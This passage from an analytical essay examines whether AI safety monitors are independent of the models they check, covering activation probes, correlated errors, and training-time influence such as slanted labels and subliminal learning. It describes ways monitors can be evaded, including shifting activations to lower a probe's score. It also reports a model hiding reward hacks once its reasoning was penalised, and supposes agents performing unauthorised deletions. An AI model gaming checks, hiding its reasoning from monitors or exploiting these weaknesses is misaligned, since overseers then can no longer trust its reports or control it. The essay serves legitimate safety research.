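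Some of Vo and colleagues' pictures contained many items, so poor counting could have caused some of the errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) mostly used pictures with few items to count, such as a rabbit with four ears. It tested 16 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

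The models' internal states often contained the right answer. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the models' vision encoders, which process the picture, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues increased the weight that 14 models gave to the relevant part of the picture, which improved accuracy by 3.3 points without adding any information. These results suggest that much of the failure comes from how the network uses the information it has encoded. This resembles Firestone and Scholl's distinction between what people see and what they conclude.

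A network can keep the image separate from its prior knowledge when a question requires it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied cases in which a model shown a blue strawberry could correctly give both the colour of that strawberry and the usual colour of strawberries. Worked examples may also help, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). They did not help in Vo and colleagues' tests, where some models treated the examples as possibly wrong.

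An encapsulated system may use its own stored information, so none of this need violate encapsulation, and none of it is penetration by a goal. But Fodor's parser stores only grammar and words, whereas a general-purpose network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and any of it may affect an answer. A monitor built this way might approve a branch deletion because such clean-ups are usually harmless, even if its activations encoded that this one was different. If the same weights also encoded a goal, nothing in the design would prevent that goal from affecting the verdict.

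### What belongs to a probe and what does not

If a network's activations contain information that its answers leave out, a monitor can try to read the activations directly. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) write the formula for a linear probe compactly as

score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the average of the activations over the text, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, the function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

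The weights w and the constant b belong to the probe. A developer can freeze them and store them where the monitored model cannot reach them. The activations h belong to the monitored model, which computes them afresh for every input. Suppose that a goal changes these activations by an amount δ. The sum inside the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

so the goal affects the score only through w·δ. For example, let h consist of two numbers, 1.5 and 4, with w = (2, 0) and b = −1. The sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. Changing the second activation does nothing, because its weight is zero. Lowering the first from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the sum to 0 and the score to 0.5, although the probe itself hasn't changed.

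Lee and Kondor call changes that a set of probes cannot detect "probe-invisible". A single linear probe may read thousands of activations, but it responds to changes along only one direction in activation space. Many irrelevant changes therefore don't affect it, but it also can't use any evidence of harm that lies in the other directions.

Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with terms that multiply activations together, and compute those terms only when the linear probe's score is uncertain. The extended probe improved accuracy by up to 10% for certain kinds of harmful request on some models. It can detect changes that a linear probe misses, but the added terms are computed from the same h, so its evidence is no more independent of the monitored model than the linear probe's.

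### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs a probe with a separate classifier. The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same sentences and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless.

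To solve this, they weighted the training error at each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's score before the sigmoid, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. Confident false alarms are penalized heavily, which suits a system where one alarm can cut off a reply.

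In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score before the sigmoid is

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with three earlier designs. They paid testers to look for ways of extracting information about weapons, and counted as serious any method that worked on most of a set of target questions:

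| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

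The last design needs the least computation because the probe handles most exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

The gain in accuracy is less certain. Testers found one serious failure of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand. A comparison on about 7,000 saved exchanges is better evidence of a gain. A probe and a separate classifier together missed fewer harmful replies than either did alone. They also missed fewer than two separate classifiers did together, partly because the probe and classifier made less similar errors. The researchers chose the best mix using those same exchanges, which makes the result look better than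 it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

This design makes the separate classifier depend on the probe, which shares a network with the model. The probe alone scores about 94.5% of exchanges, so anything that lowered its score could keep a harmful exchange from reaching the classifier. Even when a harmful exchange reaches the classifier, the probe's score has slightly more weight in the result than the classifier's.

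The probe's weights may not be fully independent of the model either. In development tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe learned from labels produced by a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. A developer could avoid this by using labels from the team's synthetic-data process, which worked about as well. Cunningham and colleagues built the system to stop dangerous misuse by people, so their figures do not measure how well it would work against a model pursuing its own goal.

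### Better evidence from larger models

One advantage of sharing the monitored model's activations is that a more capable model gives the probe more information to use. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples, and measured error as 1 − AUROC. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label. For example, one pair consisted of the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps.

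On this true-or-false task, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. With plenty of labels, it roughly followed

E = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size therefore reduced the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the largest needed about 240.

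Part of the improvement on this task may come from larger models knowing more of the facts, since a probe can't find a fact the model never learned. But errors also fell with model size on tasks such as recognising harmful requests and policy violations, so knowledge of obscure facts is not the whole explanation. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

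Wu and Wei's results show that size makes a network's internal evidence easier to read when the network has no reason to hide it. They tested probes on prepared texts, much as developers do with fixed test sets, rather than on actions a model chose in pursuit of a goal.

Probes can also outperform guard models, separate models that read a transcript and write a verdict. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of a general-purpose model as it read records of agents' actions. On six benchmarks, the probe's macro-F1 score averaged 80.7 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best guard model tested. Macro-F1 balances missed dangers against false alarms and weights safe and unsafe cases equally.

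Much of this lead came from training on examples from the same benchmarks. When Jiao and Anderson kept each benchmark out of training entirely, the simple probe scored 62.6 on one underlying model and 58.3 on another, against 61.1 for the best guard. A more elaborate readout scored 65.7 and 63.5. Fully fine-tuning the underlying models on the same data also beat the simple probe by about four points. Probes therefore look competitive and require very little compute, but they don't look generally superior.

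Their more revealing test used pairs of records with identical messages and final actions. In the unsafe record, the description of the tool the agent used lacked information needed to properly support the action. The verdicts of three guard models distinguished the two records no better than chance, but a simple readout of the same models' activations identified the unsafe record in up to 94% of pairs. Removing the same information from the description of a tool the agent never used barely changed the readout, which suggests that it was responding to the relevant change.

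### Are activations harder to shape than words?

A probe's readout is separate from the monitored model, but the activations it reads come from that model. Suppose a coding agent's goal of finishing a clean-up leads it to treat a deletion as authorised. Its activations may then resemble those it computes for commands the user did authorise. If so, a probe trained to recognise unauthorised commands from the agent's activations would give the deletion a low score, even though the probe was working as designed.

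A probe is also exposed to the agent's words. Anthropic's auto mode can delete an agent's excuses from the transcript before a separate classifier reads it, but a probe reads activations that the agent computed with those excuses in its context. To remove their effect, the developer would have to edit the transcript and run the model on it again.

Defenders of probes can reply that activations are harder to shape than words. Training rewards a model partly for how readers respond to its words, but the model uses its activations to do the task. An agent that deletes the right branches must represent, somewhere in its network, which branches the command will delete, and erasing that information could make it worse at the task. Probes' success in detecting motivated reasoning and Jiao and Anderson's matched pairs both fit this view.

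But these findings show only that activations can contain information a model's words omit, not that the activations are hard to change. A model could lower a linear probe's score by shifting its activations slightly in the one direction the probe measures, without erasing any information it needs. Further training can cause such shifts while the probe stays fixed. The reply is most convincing for a model that has never been under pressure to satisfy the probe.

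Jiao and Anderson's design avoids the shared network. Their probe reads the activations of a separate, frozen model as it processes the agent's transcript. A developer could edit that transcript first, as Anthropic does for its classifier. The design requires running a second model over the text, which took 40 milliseconds in their tests. It also misses anything that the agent's own activations contain but its transcript doesn't, such as an intention the agent never wrote down.

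## Shared mistakes without any influence

A monitor built on a separate, frozen network can still fail on the same cases as the model it checks. Suppose many programming tutorials describe a clean-up command as harmless and don't mention that it also deletes a user's local settings. A coding agent and its monitor both learned from those tutorials, so the agent runs the command and the monitor approves it.

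Neither system has influenced the other. The monitor would make the same mistake about this transcript whatever the agent's goal was, so it meets the condition for insulation. A developer who looked only at the results might still suspect influence, because the monitor would catch other systems' mistakes more often than this agent's. Cutting the connections between the two would not prevent the mistake, since it came from what both had learned beforehand.

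### The arithmetic of correlated error

Two systems have correlated errors if they make the same mistakes more often than their separate error rates would predict. To keep the example simple, consider only harmful commands, and count it as an error when a system takes one to be safe. Let p₁ be the monitored model's error rate and p₂ the monitor's. The share of commands that both misjudge is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

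where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only the product p₁p₂ remains. If the two systems misjudge exactly the same commands, ρ is 1.

Suppose each system errs on 10% of harmful commands. If their errors were independent, both would err on 1%. With a correlation of 0.28, that share would be 0.01 + 0.28 × 0.09, or about 3.5%.

Out of 1,000 harmful commands, the agent mistakes 100 for safe ones. An independent monitor would miss 10 of those 100, but the correlated monitor misses about 35. An ordinary test would measure the correlated monitor's error rate over all harmful commands, which is still 10%, even though the rate is 35% on the commands the agent misjudges.

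A correlation of this size can arise just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one harmful command in five is hard to recognise, and each system misjudges 42% of the hard commands and 2% of the easy ones. Each then has an overall error rate of 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both systems will misjudge about 3.6% of the harmful commands (0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02²).

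Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a general version of this reasoning to AI models that write software and models that check it. The model comes from Eckhardt and Lee's earlier work on software reliability:

P(flaw escapes) = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given case, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and E is the average over cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when cases that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker. Ghanem argues that similar training should increase the covariance, because a model that tends to write a faulty pattern is also likely to treat that pattern as normal.

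Ghanem's proposed measure divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the monitor in the example above missed 10% of independently chosen harmful commands, its ratio would be 3.5.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question several times, the random variation in its answers was almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model). But different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme values. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, although they had exchanged no information.

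### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method's expected reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran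 it on a million more.

The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as many as expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom is an unlikely explanation.

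Critics objected that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA-led group used a process close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent. It adds that programs can fail together without sharing a fault, because different mistakes may cause failures on the same inputs.

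*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents using models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents made this mistake across different companies' models and different programming languages.

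Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. A monitor that shares some of the monitored model's errors can likewise be well worth having, though it will catch fewer of the model's errors than its own error rate suggests.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

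Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are usually more plausible than others. Models with little else in common could choose the same wrong answer because it is a popular misconception. The comparison therefore shows that models share mistakes, but not how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture (the design of the network). More accurate models also gave the same wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

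Models from different companies also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes.

### Similarity and capability

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

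κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Goel and colleagues calculate it from the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident choice counts differently from a near tie. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

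Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 5%, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is about 0.41. If they agree on 60% of questions, κ is (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause remains unknown.

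Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of the others, which seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' result. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while many of Nogueira and colleagues' comparisons paired a strong model with a weak one. The tasks also differed. It is too early to conclude that every more capable monitor will share more of its model's mistakes.

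### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

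Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and present it as an extension of self-preference to the answers of similar models. But a judge could produce the same scores without favouring similar models. Kim and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism, in which a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one accepts it from any model. Models similar to the judge give more of these wrong answers, so they receive higher scores. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish what causes the link between similarity and scores.

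Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli then grouped the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, but this measure of difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. This suggests that the judges share weaknesses that people don't have, although an item can be hard for models even when people agree about it.

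### Text judgements and activation probes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether a monitor that reads activations makes different mistakes from one that reads text, using 15 models and five sets of true and false claims. The study paired the models and measured "false agreement", the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted. It did this once with each model's own yes-or-no answers and once with a linear probe on each model's activations, setting the thresholds so that the answers and the probes accepted equal numbers of claims.

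| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| False agreement expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| False agreement added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total false agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes reduced false agreement by 4.2 percentage points, and 3.9 of those points came from greater accuracy. The probes' errors were about as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. Another type of probe reduced false agreement even more, to 8.8%, although its errors were more correlated.

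The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims and the models had no such training. It is still good evidence against assuming that activations provide an independent second opinion. Gorbett and colleagues tested only fixed claims, so the overlap could be larger when a monitor checks another model's work.

Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with the other type of probe. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

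Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Suppose two models each judge two statements, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and look like agreement on the right answer. Counting contradictions therefore gives only a minimum for the amount of shared error.

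### Isolation and diversity need separate evidence

A monitor can be isolated from its agent without making different errors, and vice versa. The monitor trained on the same tutorials as its agent was isolated but shared the agent's mistake. A monitor from another company may have quite different weaknesses but still be misled by the agent's written excuses.

Isolation and diversity need separate tests, because a good result on one is not evidence about the other. A test of isolation varies the monitored model's goal. To show diversity, a developer has to run the monitor and the monitored model on the same cases, with known answers, and count how often both fail on the same case.

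Measurements on unrelated material may help a developer choose which pairs to test. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well their responses compress together. Models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on other tasks. Panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable panels. The link was modest, so the measure can't replace a direct test.

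Direct tests also become impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued this for safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million cases. A developer who saw no joint failures in a million test cases could not tell whether the true rate was one in 100 million or one in 10 million.

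Even an accurate measurement of the correlation between a monitor's mistakes and those of the model it checks doesn't identify the cause. The correlation could be the same whether both systems learned from the same web pages or the model labelled the monitor's training data, and only the labelling would be a case of influence.

Correlations measured on honest mistakes are also of little use for predicting whether a monitor will catch deliberate harm. An agent that recognises a command as destructive and issues it anyway hasn't misjudged it, so the monitor has no error to share. Whether the monitor catches the command depends on its accuracy on the commands such an agent would choose, which may be very different from the test cases.

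## Influence through training

A monitor that is isolated from an agent at runtime can still be biased in the agent's favour if the agent helped train it. The agent's goal would then have shaped the monitor's own store of information before the monitor judged its first real command.

Influence through training is the counterpart of diachronic influence on perception. A disputed example of the latter is that growing up among buildings changes how people see the Müller-Lyer lines. A monitor influenced through training may still count as encapsulated, but this gives a developer little reassurance, because the monitor may learn from the model it is supposed to check. People's visual systems, by contrast, learn mainly from surroundings that have no goals.

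Influence can also run from the monitor to the model it checks. If a developer trains the model on the monitor's verdicts, the model adapts to the monitor. The verdicts may then become less reliable, even though the monitor's weights stay the same.

### Training data from the monitored model

Developers often use models to write or label a monitor's training data because real examples of serious misuse are rare and human labelling is slow. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, trained their classifiers on synthetic data. People may also struggle to judge what a very capable model does. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities further exceed its overseer's, so Google DeepMind's approach uses AI to help with oversight.

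A model's goals can easily influence a monitor if the model labels the monitor's training data. A classifier learns, roughly, to score a command by how often similar training examples were labeled "harmful". Suppose a developer has 1,000 examples of harmful commands, 100 of which delete branches on a shared server. The coding agent labels them all and wrongly marks 60 as harmless. If these errors are spread evenly across all kinds of command, the classifier scores each kind at about 0.94, far above a blocking threshold of 0.5. But if the agent makes all 60 errors on the deletions because it has a goal of finishing clean-ups, the classifier scores such deletions at about 0.4 and approves them.

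The labels are 94% correct in both cases, so a spot check that only counted errors would not reveal the difference. To detect it, the developer would have to compare error rates across different kinds of commands, using labels from another source.

If the agent tends to treat clean-ups as authorised, it will produce the same labels without trying to weaken the monitor. Some evidence suggests that models can take the effects of training into account. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI reports that a model sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. The examples include adding warnings and asking developers to exclude an output from training, so they are not evidence that the model slanted anyone's training data.

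A monitor can also inherit a goal directly. Suppose a developer trains an agent to finish clean-ups whatever the consequences, then fine-tunes a copy of that agent to serve as its monitor. The copy starts with all the weights that produce the goal. Fine-tuning changes those weights only to reduce errors on the monitor's training examples. If the goal never leads to a wrong verdict on those examples, nothing in the fine-tuning works to remove it.

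The developer could avoid this by building the monitor from the base model as it was before the agent acquired the goal. The monitor would then share the base model's blind spots but not the goal. Research on subliminal learning suggests that the monitor might still pick up the goal later if it were trained on data the agent wrote, even if that data looked harmless.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

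Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write material unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. They fine-tuned a control student on material from a model without the trait. When asked neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal was, the first student was more likely than the control to show the teacher's trait. They also studied teachers with harmful dispositions, and teachers that wrote code or chains of thought.

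*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment and extended it to other traits. Each student trained on 10,000 sequences. In one case, the teacher's instructions gave it a preference for Donald Trump. A student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B then named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

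The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from control sequences. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a developer who looked through such data for signs of a preference would probably find none.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified version of the argument considers a single output. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount t, and let g record how strongly the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g·t. One small training step to reduce this difference moves the student's weights by

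s = η (g·t) g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

s·t = η (g·t)²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's direction, and usually moves it partly in that direction. This holds even if the output has nothing to do with owls. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would depend on its weights differently, and the product could be positive or negative.

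### How far the effect reaches

Several experiments fit this explanation. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student built from the same model became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, while a student built from a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control.

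But shared initial weights are not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, mostly using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that named the teacher's animal with higher probability than every control student did, and measured how much those students had gained:

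| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pre-training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these effects were statistically distinguishable from chance, but earlier studies with fewer runs could easily have missed them. Most were small when the models differed, though one student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61 points. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that its general language ability had deteriorated.

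Different starting weights gave less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In this method, the student writes a passage and learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and models of the same origin had no consistent advantage. This happened partly because the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names, even though the passages contained no animals. In one version of the experiment, removing those names from the calculation left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

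Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest with a moderate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the word "artifact" seems too strong. However, Nief and colleagues tested much larger models, which are closer to those a developer would use.

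Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depended heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student trained under Qwen's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that instruction present, but in only 12.9% without it. Some models seem hardly susceptible. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. In Qwen, they found that training on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals.

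### What subliminal learning implies for a monitor

These experiments tested preferences and skills but did not test judgments about dangerous commands. A monitor that acquired a preference for owls could still judge branch deletions accurately. To affect its judgments, the trait would have to be something like leniency towards clean-ups, and it would have to persist through training on correctly labelled examples of harmful clean-ups. The student models in these experiments were not trained against the trait in this way.

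The risk is greatest when the monitor and the agent come from the same base model and the agent writes the monitor's training data. A developer could not then rely on filtering out suspicious text. A monitor from another model family should greatly reduce the risk if it learns only from text, but it offers less protection if it learns to imitate the agent's probabilities.

The importance of the prompt is less reassuring for monitors than for general-purpose assistants. An assistant receives many different prompts, so a trait tied to one of them may rarely appear. A monitor usually works under the same fixed instructions it had during training, and Nief and colleagues found the most transfer when the prompt stayed the same.

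Checking the finished monitor for the agent's known traits may also not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes raised a student's preference for a different colour more than for the same one. An agent's tendency to delete branches might similarly make a monitor lenient towards some other kind of command.

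A goal can also reach a monitor through training in more ordinary ways than subliminal learning. Slanted labels can mislead a monitor from any model family, and a monitor that is a copy of the agent inherits the agent's goal without being trained on any data from it.

### When the shared network changes

If a developer keeps training a model, the scores of a probe that reads it can change even if nobody touches the probe. The probe depends on layers that the model also uses for its main task, called the shared trunk, and training for that task can change those layers.

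Suppose a probe has weights w = (1, −1) and flags any command that scores above 0.5. For a harmful deletion, the trunk computes activations h = (0.9, 0.2), so the score is

w·h = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

and the probe flags the command. The developer then trains the agent to write better code, with no thought of the probe. For the same command, the trunk now computes h = (0.4, 0.3). The score becomes

w·h = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

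and the command passes, although w never changed.

The probe's weights were already frozen. Freezing the trunk as well would have kept the score at 0.7, but the agent could then have learned only through layers that the probe doesn't read.

Retraining the probe may work, depending on how the trunk now represents harmless commands. If the trunk computes (0.2, 0.1) for a typical harmless command, the old probe scores that command 0.1 too, so no threshold can separate it from the harmful deletion. A retrained probe with weights (1, 1) would score the harmful command 0.7 and the harmless one 0.3, and the old threshold would work again. But if the trunk now computes (0.4, 0.3) for both, no probe that reads these activations can tell the two commands apart. Retraining also requires labels, and a developer who gets them from the agent lets it influence the probe again by slanting them.

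Alternatively, the developer can train the trunk and the probe together, adjusting the shared weights to reduce a combined error:

total error = task error + λ × probe error

where λ sets how much the probe's accuracy matters. This encourages the trunk to keep harmful and harmless commands distinguishable, at least on the labelled examples. It differs from rewarding the agent for low probe scores on its own work. An agent can earn that reward either by behaving well or by computing activations that the probe doesn't recognise as harmful.

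The drop from 0.7 to 0.1 came from unrelated training, not from the content of any goal, so it would not count as cognitive penetration in Pylyshyn's sense. It resembles adrenaline blurring a person's vision. A developer can detect such accidental drift by rerunning the model and probe on the same labelled commands after each update. This test may miss changes that affect only what the agent computes while pursuing a goal of its own.

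### When verdicts feed back into training

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an unusually clear account of a model adapting to a check on its reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes.

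The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who tracked only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

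The false-negative rate of a monitor that relied on such admissions would have more than tripled, from about 112 in every 1,000 shortcuts to 364, even if the monitor had not changed. Training changed the text the monitor read, so this is influence through the input, but no filter on that text could restore an admission that the model never wrote.

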